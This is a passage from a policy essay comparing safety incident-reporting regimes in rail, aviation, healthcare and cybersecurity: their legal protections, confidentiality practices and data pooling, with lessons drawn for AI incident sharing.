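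The FRA has made it easier for railroads to join C3RS. Its rules require railroads to revoke the certification of train drivers and conductors who break certain operating rules, so each railroad that joined needed a waiver. The FRA's *Qualification and Certification of Locomotive Engineers and Conductors* (2026), a rule published in April, makes this exemption permanent. The rule reduces paperwork but is unlikely to attract many railroads by itself, because the FRA had never refused a waiver. Unions objected that the rule lets a railroad and the FRA sign an agreement without them, which they said would reduce trust and reporting. The FRA replied that requiring a union signature could exclude employees who have no union.

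A trial at one unnamed Class I railroad shows how hard it is to build trust quickly. The railroad planned to run C3RS at three terminals for 12 months and later extended the trial to about 18, whereas the Federal Railroad Administration's first C3RS demonstration lasted five years. Review team members told evaluators that employees remained wary, according to the agency's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026). The railroad had previously ended other safety initiatives after a year, so employees may have expected this one to end too.

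The failure that had led to ASRS also recurred in the trial, this time within one company. Each terminal had its own review team. One team found that outdated terminology was causing a safety problem and corrected it locally. When the evaluators asked, the team agreed that other terminals probably had the same problem, but it had not recommended a wider change.

### Whether an independent host is enough

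C3RS has had two independent hosts, including the one that runs ASRS, and most railroads still stayed out. Wei and Heim therefore cite it as a warning against assuming that the ASRS model will work for AI. Pilots could report to ASRS without asking their airlines because the FAA could offer them immunity from its own penalties. Rail employees also needed protection from their employers, so the employers had to agree. A railroad that valued its power to discipline could keep its whole workforce out.

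C3RS is also less independent than ASRS once a report leaves NASA, because the review team includes the railroad's managers and usually an inspector from the FRA, which regulates the railroad. One Class I railroad told GAO it was concerned that what an inspector heard in the team's meetings might affect later inspections. The FRA and NASA said there had never been a known breach of confidentiality, and that everyone involved had agreed to use the information only to improve safety. That agreement may not reassure a railroad that expects the same inspector to return.

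Employees may not take part even when their railroad has joined C3RS. Amtrak had joined before one of its trains hit a backhoe near Chester, Pennsylvania, in April 2016, killing two workers and injuring 39 other people. But CBS News reported that the rail unions had temporarily withdrawn during a contract dispute and after Amtrak introduced a zero-tolerance safety policy. NTSB investigators found more than two dozen unsafe conditions and hostility between workers and managers. They said a programme like C3RS could have prevented the accident. NASA remained as independent as before, so the unions must have withdrawn because of their relations with Amtrak.

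Independence may still be useful. The FRA has tried making review more independent for small railroads, where managers can easily guess who reported. Since 2022 it has funded the Short Line Safety Institute, a non-profit, to review reports for several small railroads at once, so that a railroad's own managers no longer sit on the review team. Three railroads joined this way in 2022. All three were still members in August 2026, and a fourth had joined them. Four of the other 15 entries from 2022 had gone by then. The numbers are too small to prove much, but they are consistent with small railroads preferring an outside reviewer.

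Aviation also has a programme that more closely resembles C3RS, the Aviation Safety Action Program. It covers only employees of companies that have signed agreements, and concentrates on changes within each company. The company programmes send their reports to NASA, which adds them to the ASRS database without identifying details. An airline can therefore act on a report itself while the rest of the industry still hears about it. Multer and colleagues suggest the programme as a model for improving C3RS. Amtrak has separately urged the FRA to offer railroads better incentives to join, as it says the FAA did for airlines.

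### Independence and authority

An independent host cannot compel anyone to report. Justin Flores, a reader who replied to Accascina, argued that this would be a particular weakness in AI, because outsiders often learn of a failure only when the company discloses it, whereas air traffic controllers can see an aircraft in the wrong place without a report. Flores also doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies the immunity that encourages pilots to report. Accascina called this a very good point but replied that a common record would still be better than none.

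Regulators usually get a separate channel. US railroads must file monthly reports to the Federal Railroad Administration on certain accidents, including those that cause injuries or damage above a threshold ($11,300 in 2022). They must report deaths immediately. C3RS, the confidential system for reporting close calls, does not accept reports of these accidents, so a railroad cannot use it to avoid reporting to the regulator. Trout and colleagues propose a similar division for AI, with compulsory disclosure of severe incidents and a voluntary, anonymised database at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

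A second channel restores only part of the missing authority. The FRA can investigate a derailment that a railroad had to report, but a C3RS review team that learns of a near miss still depends on the railroad to act. ASRS partly addresses this by sending alerts to organisations with the power to make changes. The NTSB also has no regulatory power and relies on influence. According to Wei and Heim, companies take part in its investigations partly because they want access to the information.

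Running two channels also means deciding which events belong in each. At one railroad, 8% to 10% of C3RS reports concerned possible rule violations that managers already knew about and for which discipline was pending. Review team members told GAO that they spent most of their meeting time discussing whether the employees had reported soon enough to qualify for protection, which left less time to work out why the incidents had happened.

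## Legal protection for those who report

Legal protection for people who report incidents has to specify which penalties it removes, which acts it excludes and who decides borderline cases. These details matter because one incident can have several consequences for the same person. A pilot who strays into the wrong airspace may lose a licence or a job and may later have to explain the mistake in court, but a promise from the regulator protects only the licence. Lawmakers and regulators have therefore developed several forms of protection, each against a different threat.

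| Protection | What it prevents | What it usually leaves out | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver of penalty | A fine or suspension for the act that the person reported | Deliberate acts, crimes, accidents | The regulator, then an appeal body or court |
| Bar on use in enforcement | The regulator using the report as evidence | Evidence from other sources | The regulator, then a court |
| Privilege | The other side in a lawsuit obtaining or using the report | Original records, such as a patient's chart | The judge in the lawsuit |
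| Exemption from public-records law | Journalists, rivals and others obtaining the report from government | Copies outside government | The agency that has the report, then a court |
| Exemption from antitrust law | Legal action against competitors for exchanging information | Price-fixing and other collusion | A court |

### The ASRS waiver

Because NASA removes names from ASRS reports, the waiver matters mainly when the FAA learns of the event some other way, for instance because a controller saw the aircraft on radar. The FAA's policy, in its Advisory Circular 00-46, treats a prompt report to NASA as evidence of a constructive attitude. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, and the finding goes on the pilot's record, but it imposes no fine or suspension if four conditions hold:

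- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence or qualification.
- No FAA enforcement action has found the pilot in violation of the rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that the report went to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

Pilots prove that they filed a report with a slip that NASA date-stamps and sends back. They can file as many reports as they like, but because of the five-year condition, a pilot can generally use the waiver only once in that period.

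A separate federal regulation bars the FAA from using an ASRS report, or anything derived from it, in enforcement. The bar also does not cover reports of accidents or crimes. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, without removing the reporter's name. A pilot who reports an accident or crime to NASA therefore gets no confidentiality, no immunity and no protection against the report being used in enforcement.

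The first condition is the hardest to interpret. In July 1979 an airliner bound for Sheridan, Wyoming, landed by mistake at the much smaller airport in Buffalo, Wyoming. The captain reported the mistake to NASA and claimed the waiver, but a federal appeals court refused it in *Ferguson v. NTSB* (1982). The court reasoned that someone who turns suddenly and knocks over a cup of coffee has spilled it inadvertently, but someone who chose to leave the cup on the edge of a moving table has not, even though neither wanted a spill. By the same logic, the waiver covers a pilot who misreads an altimeter but not one who chooses not to look at it.

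The captain had obviously not meant to land at the wrong airport. The waiver therefore excludes honest mistakes that follow from a careless choice, and a pilot deciding whether to report may not know whether a court would later put the mistake in that category. Reporting is still usually the better choice, because the report itself cannot become evidence and the pilot gives up only the time it takes to write it.

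### Joint review in the Aviation Safety Action Program

ASRS does not stop an employer from disciplining a pilot. The Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) tries to fix this by involving the employer and the union. Wei and Heim count it among at least eight voluntary reporting programmes that the FAA maintains for aviation workers. An airline, the FAA and usually a union sign an agreement for one group of employees, such as pilots or mechanics, and each appoints a member to a committee that reviews every report.

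Suppose a crew climbs 500 feet above its assigned altitude. The pilots file a report, typically within 24 hours of the end of their working day. The committee rejects reports that involve crime, drugs, alcohol, deliberate falsification or an intentional disregard for safety. If it accepts the report, its members try to agree on a response. They might send the crew for extra training or ask the airline to change a checklist, but the pilots face no fine or suspension. A pilot who refuses the training can lose the protection.

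The members decide by consensus, which means everyone has to accept the outcome, even if they don't think it's ideal. If they can't agree on a case that may involve a violation, the FAA's member decides. The airline therefore gives up more control than the FAA does, since a manager who wants to punish the crew has to persuade a union representative and a government inspector.

Several airlines struggled to agree on this with their unions. American Airlines had pioneered the idea in 1994. Between 2006 and 2008, the programmes for pilots at American, Delta and Comair, Delta's regional subsidiary, all stopped after disputes about whether managers could discipline pilots over events they had reported. The FAA had not withdrawn its own commitments at any of the three airlines.

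American and Delta later revived their programmes, and Congress supported expanding ASAP. After a regional airliner crashed near Buffalo, New York, in 2009, a 2010 law required the FAA to plan for ASAP at every scheduled passenger airline. A 2012 law exempted ASAP reports from public-records requests. In 2018 Congress added a presumption that a voluntary report qualifies for the programme, so the burden now falls on whoever wants to exclude it. These laws did not settle the original argument, because each airline's agreement with its employees still governs discipline.

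In 2009 the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation also criticised ASAP, concluding that it was a potentially valuable safety tool but that weak FAA guidance had allowed inconsistent use and potential abuse. An airline that distrusts the programme and an auditor who finds it too lenient are both reacting to the fact that a committee with a union member on it decides who gets protection.

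### Lawsuits and what firms write down

A regulator's promise also does not bind the people who sue after an accident. Each side in a US lawsuit can normally demand relevant documents from the other through a process called discovery, unless a rule called a privilege allows someone to withhold them.

US courts have disagreed about whether ASAP reports are privileged. In 1997, a federal judge in Florida recognised a qualified privilege for American Airlines' ASAP material in a case over the airline's December 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia. In 2008, a federal judge in Kentucky refused to recognise the same privilege in a case over Comair's August 2006 crash in Lexington. Pilots at both airlines had reported under essentially the same kind of programme, so their protection depended on which court later heard the case.

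In healthcare, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects those who report. It created patient safety organizations, which collect and analyse reports from hospitals and doctors. A hospital that prepares an analysis for one of these organizations and sends it there can generally refuse to produce it in civil, criminal or administrative proceedings. The analysis is also exempt from public-records requests, and the hospital may not punish an employee for reporting. Anyone who improperly discloses the material faces a fine.

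The Act does not protect the patient's medical record, bills or any other original record, or information that the hospital keeps separately from its reporting system. So a family can learn from the chart that a nurse gave ten times the intended dose of a drug, and can question the nurse under oath, but it cannot get the hospital's confidential analysis of why the pharmacy's labels made that mistake likely. A judge can release protected material for a criminal trial, but only after examining it in private and finding that it contains evidence of a crime and that this evidence is not reasonably available elsewhere.

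The boundary is less clear when a state requires a hospital to keep incident reports and the hospital puts them into its protected system. Kentucky's highest court held in *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014) that a hospital could not use the federal Act to withhold reports of a kind that state rules required. Hospitals therefore have an incentive to keep one set of documents for the authorities and another for learning, which adds work for busy staff.

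Most firms that suffer a cyberattack have no such statute for their investigations. They rely on the ordinary rules that protect communications with lawyers and documents made for litigation, so they put a lawyer in charge. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), by Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods, examines the consequences through interviews with more than sixty people involved in responding to breaches. Lawyers often told the forensic investigators not to recommend improvements, limited their direct contact with the client, and restricted who inside the firm could read the findings. They sometimes asked for no written report.

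After a hacker stole data on about 100 million Americans from Capital One in 2019, the bank's law firm hired the security company Mandiant to investigate. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to give Mandiant's report to the customers who were suing. The court reasoned that the bank already had a contract with Mandiant and would have wanted a similar report even without a lawsuit. The bank had also given the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. Other firms could easily conclude that it is safest for investigators to write little and share their findings with few people.

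This damages the reporting loop before anybody decides whether to share. The firm reduces its expected cost of exposure in the earlier inequality by writing less down, which leaves an industry group with less analysis to pass on. This also suggests that the form of a privilege matters as much as its strength. The healthcare Act protects an analysis only if the hospital sends it to somebody who can learn from it, whereas protection through lawyers is more secure if the firm keeps the analysis to itself.

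Legal immunity removes only one of the obstacles to reporting. In one survey, 72% of physicians said that legal protection would make them more likely to report, but their answers were hypothetical and don't show how many more reports it would bring. Reporters in the South Australian survey already had legal immunity, and the time that reporting takes and the lack of feedback still deterred many of them.

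### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

Security officers want to warn others about an attack while it is still going on, but their company's lawyers worry about liability, a security executive explained in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cuts Imperil Private Sector Cybersecurity Cooperation*. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was meant to make lawyers willing to approve these warnings.

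Suppose a bank finds malicious software on its network that is sending data to an unfamiliar server. It gives the server's address to a rival bank and to the government. The Act protects it in several ways:

- Nobody can successfully sue the bank for sharing the address, provided it followed the Act's rules, and a court must promptly dismiss a case that tries.
- The exchange between the two banks does not break antitrust law.
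- The government may not release the information in response to a public-records request.
- Regulators may not use what the bank shared to take enforcement action against its lawful activities.

The protection covers "cyber threat indicators", such as the server's address or a description of the software, and "defensive measures" against such threats. Before sharing, the bank has to remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat. Antitrust law still applies if the two banks discuss interest rates. The Act also protects the bank only for sharing the information, so customers whose data the attacker stole can still sue it over its poor security. This leaves a gap for a firm whose main fear is that warning others will reveal its own negligence.

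The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published guidance on the Act in February 2016 and, according to Defense Daily, had to update it that June because companies wanted to know how far the Act covered sharing with each other as well as with the government.

Congress set the Act to expire after ten years, on 30 September 2025. Its protections lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026 (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). Companies could still share information during those weeks, but the Act did not protect what they newly shared. Each time, Congress revived the Act for only a few months. The latest extension, part of a temporary spending bill, runs out on 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

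In the first week of December 2026, the Act was still in force but due to expire within days. Hardly anyone in Congress objects to what it does. But Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, wants any long renewal to include an unrelated ban on federal officials pressing social media companies to restrict speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). The House included a ten-year extension in its version of the annual defence bill but the Senate did not, and 35 business groups wrote to the negotiators on 1 November asking them to keep the extension (Starks, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, 2026).

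The lapses are a rough test of how much the protection matters, and so far it seems to matter less than the business groups suggest. Michael Daniel, who runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call that there had not been "too much change" in sharing. Daniel did think the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or sharing more. This is one person's impression, and Daniel's members had already joined a group, agreed on terms and got used to dealing with each other, unlike a company whose lawyers are considering the question for the first time. The lapses were also short, and a firm might reasonably have expected Congress to restore the protection. One of the Senate bills would have made it retroactive.

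Daniel thought the Act's definitions could be stretched to cover much of what companies need to share about AI, but he wanted Congress to add newer threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Bureaucracy Times also cites a November 2026 GAO report in which experts named uncertainty about liability as a key reason companies are reluctant to share information about AI tools voluntarily.

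### CIPAC and ANCHOR-CI

The 2015 Act covers technical information about threats. Companies and officials also need longer discussions, for example about which pipelines would be hardest to replace or how hospitals would cope if a cloud provider failed. The Federal Advisory Committee Act normally requires groups that give the US government collective advice to meet in public. In 2006 DHS set up the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) and exempted it from that law. Advisers to DHS had warned that open discussions could show attackers where to strike, and DHS (2006) said the exemption would bring in information that it would not otherwise receive.

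In March 2025 DHS abolished CIPAC with little explanation. Industry representatives said several industries then stopped discussing some sensitive matters with the government. The oil and gas industry stopped passing on the findings of its cyber working group until DHS restored legal protections, according to FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026). This is better evidence that protection matters than anything from the lapses of the 2015 Act, but the abolition also ended the meetings and probably annoyed people, so the loss of legal protection may not fully explain the drop in sharing.

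The replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), arrived on 1 July 2026. It keeps the exemption from open-meeting rules and adds councils for regions and for cross-industry problems. Some sharing groups reacted coolly. Errol Weiss, the chief security officer of Health-ISAC, said that industry leaders had "counted on the legal protections" in CIPAC to speak candidly, and Smart Cities Dive reported that the new system lacked its predecessor's liability protections. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* says that CIPAC had protected executives from antitrust and regulatory exposure. FDD, a Washington research institute, disagrees, saying that ANCHOR-CI preserves CIPAC's legal protections.

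CIPAC's rules mostly support FDD. DHS's *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2022) contains no waiver of liability or exemption from antitrust law. It says that the council's activities are subject to all applicable laws and that its records are subject to the Freedom of Information Act, the main US public-records law. Participants who wanted to keep a document from the public had to mark it and rely on another statute, such as the 2015 Act. In CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, a former official of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran CIPAC and runs its successor, says it is a common misconception that CIPAC's records were exempt from the public-records law.

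The procedures in the charter may explain why executives nevertheless felt protected. Meetings were customarily closed, participants could not repeat what they heard to the press without written permission, and a federal official had to attend and could adjourn the meeting if it strayed from its purpose. A lawyer might well have been comfortable sending a client to such a meeting. But these procedures did not provide immunity, and they would have been little use to a company that was sued.

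The critics have a stronger case about what ANCHOR-CI leaves open. CIPAC's industry councils chose their own members, whereas CISA's director approves every member of the new ones and can appoint others. The founding notice also omits many of the old charter's detailed rules, including those on ethics and record-keeping, which HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* expects to appear in later bylaws. Until they do, a company can't be sure who will take part in meetings or what the government will record. CIPAC also lasted only two years at a time, so the term WaterISAC complained about in ANCHOR-CI isn't new.

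Neither council has its own protection from lawsuits, so their members depend on the 2015 Act for any liability and antitrust protection they have, and that Act keeps expiring. CIPAC was vulnerable in a different way, because a single cabinet secretary could abolish it, and one did after nearly two decades.

### Wrongdoers, victims and just culture

Protecting reporters also protects some who deserve to be punished. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed compulsory checks for fuselage cracks on 46 aircraft. It reported this under a programme that spares a company from fines if it discloses a violation and stops it immediately. Southwest kept flying the aircraft for days, but an FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure anyway. Two FAA inspectors eventually took the matter to Congress. The FAA proposed a fine of $10.2 million in 2008, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million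 the next year.

The programme's written conditions would have denied Southwest protection, but they failed because the official who applied them was too close to the airline. This is a stronger argument for having someone else check whether the conditions are met, as ASAP's committees and the courts do, than against immunity itself.

The usual reply to the objection is just culture, the rule that honest mistakes go unpunished while recklessness and deliberate violations are punished. In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), the psychologist James Reason described a way to tell them apart, which is to consider whether someone else with the same training would likely have done the same thing in the same situation. If so, punishing the person who did it will not make the next person safer. The test works well for slips but less well for shortcuts that a whole workplace has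 adopted, because if every mechanic at a depot skips the same inspection, all of them are excused. That may be right for the mechanics, but somebody still has to find out who let the habit develop.

EU Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, turns the principle into rules for incident reports throughout civil aviation. Governments may not bring proceedings over unpremeditated or inadvertent violations that they know about only because somebody reported them. Employers may not use a report against the employee who made it or against colleagues it mentions. The protection for colleagues should make reporting easier for staff who would otherwise stay silent out of loyalty. Each organisation must also consult its staff and then write down how it will apply just culture.

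The Regulation does not protect wilful misconduct. It also does not protect someone who severely disregards an obvious risk and profoundly fails to take the care that the situation plainly required, if this causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety. This is a much higher bar for losing protection than the one in *Ferguson*, and a pilot who had merely been careless would probably keep it. But national criminal law overrides the ban on proceedings, so a prosecutor in one country may charge a controller for conduct that would not be prosecuted in a neighbouring country. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and former airline pilot, argues in *Just Culture* (2007) that who draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct matters more than where it is. People report when they trust whoever will judge them, and few of them know a prosecutor well enough to have that trust.

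Reports from Danish air traffic controllers rose sharply after a change in the law in 2001. The new law gave controllers immunity for incidents that they reported promptly, with exceptions for accidents, sabotage and gross negligence. They had filed 15 reports in the previous year and filed 980 in the first year of the new system, according to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004). Immunity was not the only likely cause, because the same law also made reporting compulsory and made it an offence to reveal what was in a report. But a duty to report would probably have produced far fewer reports if each one could have led to a penalty.

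Victims have a different complaint, which is that a privilege can keep them from finding out what happened. A grieving family may care more about that than about punishing a nurse. In 2004 Florida voters amended the state constitution to give patients access to records of adverse medical incidents, and in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017) the state's highest court ruled that the federal patient-safety Act did not override the amendment. A Florida hospital that files a candid report may therefore have to give it to the patient's lawyer.

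Defenders of privilege argue, with some justification, that withholding a report takes nothing from the family if nobody would otherwise have written it, since the chart and the witnesses are still available. But the family often can't interpret the chart, and it most wants the hospital's explanation. England has addressed this by regulating what healthcare providers tell patients rather than the reports themselves. Since 2014, NHS organisations have had a legal duty to tell patients about serious harm from their care, apologise, and explain what they know so far.

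## Keeping reports confidential and controlling who sees them

Confidentiality can protect reporters even from people who aren't bound by any legal promise, such as colleagues, customers and journalists. But hiding a detail to protect the reporter can also keep it from someone who could have used it.

### Anonymous, confidential and open reports

In an anonymous system, only the reporter knows who sent the report. In a confidential system, the recipient knows the reporter's name but keeps it from everyone else. In an open system, the name stays on the report.

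| | Anonymous | Confidential | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows the name | Only the reporter | The recipient, perhaps briefly | Everyone who reads the report |
| Follow-up questions | Difficult or impossible | Possible while the recipient has the name | Possible for any reader |
| Reliability | Hard to check | The recipient can check with the reporter | Readers can check, but reporters may leave out whatever embarrasses them |

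Follow-up questions matter because people often leave out what an analyst most needs, as NASA found with most of its rail reports. If those reports had been anonymous, NASA could not have phoned the people who sent them. The recipient of anonymous reports also can't tell whether ten complaints about a manager come from ten employees or from one with a grudge.

Open reporting avoids these problems but discourages people from reporting. Wei and Heim cite evidence that a lack of confidentiality may also change which kinds of incident people report, so an open system may receive a less representative set of reports as well as fewer of them. They found that systems in which companies must report are mostly open or confidential. An authority could hardly enforce a duty to report if it did not know which companies had reported.

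### How ASRS handles one report

A report to ASRS is confidential when it arrives and anonymous by the time NASA has finished with it. Suppose a captain taxiing in heavy rain nearly turns onto a closed stretch of pavement because the painted X that marks it is hard to see. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describe what happens to the captain's report:

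1. The captain fills in a form online or on paper. One section, the identification strip, asks for the captain's name and contact details, and the rest describes the event. NASA stamps the report with the date and time.
2. Two analysts read it within five working days and decide how to handle it. If the hazard looks serious, NASA removes the identifying details and alerts an organisation with the power to fix it.
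3. NASA combines the report with any others about the same event, such as one from the controller.
4. The analysts choose which reports to study in detail. One of them may phone the captain, for instance to ask how the pavement looked from the cockpit.
5. NASA sends the strip back to the captain, who can use it to claim the waiver of penalties. NASA keeps no copy.
6. The analysts remove anything else that could identify the captain or other people in the report.
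7. After a final check, the record goes into the public database and NASA destroys the original.

The captain is invented, but in 2023 NASA did send a notice about markings at Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that it would repaint an X, enlarge it and move it closer to the runway edge, so that nobody would mistake the pavement for part of the taxiway.

NASA (2021) describes removing details from a report as a case-by-case process that requires operational expertise, because the analyst has to protect the people involved and still preserve the safety lesson. Leaving out the airport's name would make the captain harder to identify, but readers would not know which airport needs to repaint its X.

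NASA has to ask the captain any questions before it returns the strip, because afterward it can't phone. A question that occurs to an analyst a year later will go unanswered. Once NASA has destroyed the original report, nobody can compare the database entry with the captain's own words. But a court or a hacker can't get the captain's name from NASA either, because NASA no longer has it. The FAA said in 2021 that there had been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

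The protection is weaker when an airline forwards a report from its own internal programme, because the airline may still have a copy after NASA destroys its own.

### The Traffic Light Protocol

Cybersecurity teams often need the details that ASRS would remove, such as the address of an attacker's server, so they tend to keep the details and restrict who can read them. The usual tool is the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that show how widely a recipient may share a message. The current standard, *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, from the international Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), dates from August 2022.

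Suppose attackers have stolen passwords from staff at a college. The college's security officer sends this warning to a counterpart at a university: "Attackers are using a fake payroll login page at this address. Block it and reset the password of anyone who used it." The table shows what the university's officer could do with the message under each label.

| Label | Who may see the message | What the university's officer may do |
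|---|---|---|
| RED | The individual recipients | Read it, but show it to nobody else |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it | Pass it to the staff who run the university's firewall |
| AMBER | Also the organisation's clients who need it | Also warn a small school whose network the university protects |
| GREEN | The wider community, but not through public channels | Also warn security staff at other universities |
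| CLEAR | Anyone | Post it on a public website |

A source can label parts of a message separately. The college might use amber for the address and red for its account of which staff fell for the trick. Recipients can also act on some information without passing it on. CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) says an organisation may use an AMBER+STRICT message to protect outsiders as long as it doesn't show them the document. The university could therefore block the fake page on the school's network without explaining why.

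An amber message could spread widely if each client passed it to its contractors and those contractors passed it to their other clients. CISA points out that amber would then mean the same as green, so it tells government agencies to relabel amber messages as AMBER+STRICT when forwarding them to the organisations they serve.

Sharing groups interpret the labels differently. CISA says an organisation should not give an amber message to an outside security contractor without the source's permission. FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules*, which cover the financial sector, and the policy of REN-ISAC (2023), which serves universities and research networks, both allow this if the contractor is bound by contract to keep the message confidential. CISA also advises people to treat unlabelled remarks in a conversation as public, whereas both ISACs generally treat unlabelled information as amber. A college that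 belongs to one group and talks to members of another would be wise to state the restriction in words, which the standard allows.

The labels don't hide who sent a message, so groups need separate rules for that. FS-ISAC leaves the reporting member's name off its alerts unless the member agrees to include it. REN-ISAC tells members to paraphrase emails from its lists instead of forwarding them, because the headers may reveal the source. FS-ISAC also keeps regulators out of its channels, except for authorised staff who need the information for purposes such as protecting their own systems.

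If the university's officer posted the amber warning on a public forum, any penalty would have to come from the group's own rules or another agreement, because the protocol is not legally binding. REN-ISAC requires anyone who suspects a breach, even an accidental one, to tell its membership committee immediately. After a review, the consequences can range from a reminder of the rules, through counselling or a reprimand, to loss of membership. FS-ISAC sends disputes that the parties can't settle to binding arbitration. Its former members must still observe the red and amber restrictions.

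These penalties may deter future leaks, but they can't undo one that has already happened. Once the attackers have read the forum, they can move their fake page to a new address. The group also has to work out who leaked the message, which gets harder the more people received it.

### Pooling data with a neutral party

Competitors can also learn from each other's data without seeing it. Each sends its data to a neutral organisation, which combines it and returns only the overall results. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, does this for aviation in the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme. The success of ASIAS inspired a programme for carmakers, the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which MITRE has the same role.

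| | ASIAS | PARTS |
|---|---|---|
| Started | 2007 | 2018 |
| What members submit | Digital flight data, and safety reports from crews and mechanics | Which driver-assistance features their vehicles have |
| What MITRE combines it with | Data on air traffic, weather and procedures | Police crash reports |
| Who can query the detailed data | ASIAS analysts, under agreements with its owners | MITRE |
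| What members see | Aggregate results | Aggregate results and a private comparison for each carmaker |
| What the regulator sees | Some results, with limited access for inspectors | Aggregate results only |

The information on ASIAS's data and who can access it comes mainly from ASIAS itself. NBAA, an association of business-aircraft operators, says MITRE's role as a trusted third party reassures operators who worry about privacy.

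NHTSA's *PARTS*, a page from the US road safety regulator, lists nine published reports and 13 carmakers that have contributed data and together account for about 90% of the country's new vehicle sales. In the largest study described in MITRE's *Partnering to Advance Traffic Safety* (2025), MITRE linked carmakers' data on the features of 98 million vehicles to police reports of 21.2 million crashes in 16 states. Vehicles with automatic emergency braking had 49% fewer crashes in which they ran into the vehicle ahead. The reduction rose from 46% for the 2015 to 2017 models to 52% for the 2021 to 2023 models, so the technology seems to have improved. A version designed to detect pedestrians and other people outside vehicles reduced crashes with them by only 9%.

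Later work found that automatic braking reduced such rear-end crashes with moderate or worse injuries by 55%. An estimate that adjusted for each vehicle's mileage put the reduction in all rear-end crashes at 50%, close to the 48% from the established method. A single carmaker would have struggled to produce these results using only data from its own vehicles.

However, the published figures don't show which carmaker's brakes work best. If one carmaker's system prevented only 20% of these crashes, the carmaker could learn this from its private comparison, but PARTS would not tell buyers or the regulator. Carmakers might not share their data on any other terms. PARTS also makes decisions by consensus, so a carmaker could presumably block a study it expected to be embarrassing.

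ASIAS has similarly restricted access for the regulator's own staff. DOT OIG, the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation, found in 2013 that ASIAS held confidential safety data from 95% of scheduled airline operations. But Guzzetti (2013) reported in *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* that inspectors' access to ASIAS remained limited. DOT OIG (2021) later found that inspectors received some ASIAS information but could not see national trends that might have improved their oversight.

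National trends can be shared without identifying an airline, so withholding them seems to have protected no one. Naming the airline would be riskier. An inspector who saw that one airline's crews repeatedly approached runways too fast could intervene, but the airline might then stop supplying the data. Access to data also does not guarantee action, as the response to ASIAS data before the 2025 collision near Washington showed.

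### When removing the name is not enough

Combining reports into totals can hide one airline among many, but a member of a small group is much harder to hide. Suppose five banks share fraud reports. Four identify customers on the phone by asking security questions, and Bank E uses voice recognition. The group circulates a report, without naming the bank, that a criminal used a cloned voice to pass a bank's voice check and emptied three accounts. Anyone who knows how the five banks identify callers will know that the report came from Bank E.

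If the report had given no clues, an outsider would have had a one-in-five chance of guessing the source, and another member would have had a one-in-four chance because it could rule itself out. More generally, if k members fit the description and are equally likely to be the source, an outsider has a 1/k chance of guessing correctly, and another member that fits has a 1/(k − 1) chance. If only two of the banks used voice recognition, the one that had not been robbed would know that the other had. So at least three members must fit the description for everyone except the source to be unsure.

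The group could change what it circulates in several ways.

| Method | What the banks would read | What it hides | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | "Criminals got past members' caller checks seven times this year." | Which bank suffered which fraud | How the criminals did it |
| Delay | The full report, six months later | When the fraud happened | Six months in which others could have acted |
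| Abstraction | "A criminal impersonated a customer and passed an identity check." | The use of voice recognition | The warning about cloned voices |

Aggregation can fail to keep reports confidential if too few members contribute. If the seven frauds came from only two banks, the one that reported three knows the other had four. The group can avoid this by publishing a total only when at least three banks have contributed to it, or more than three if some of them might share their figures with each other.

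Delay does little to conceal Bank E's identity, because it will probably still be the only bank with voice recognition in six months. Delay works better when the timing would identify the reporter, as it can on a railroad where managers know who was on shift.

Abstraction protects Bank E better, because any of the five banks could have sent the vaguer report. The other four lose little today, because they don't use the kind of check a cloned voice can defeat. But if one of them is about to buy a voice-recognition system, it misses the most useful warning it could have had. The group could ask Bank E for permission to send that bank the full report under a red label. It could also pool its reports with those of banks abroad, so that more banks fit each description. Any industry with few firms, including frontier AI development, faces this problem.

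### When outsiders cannot see the reports

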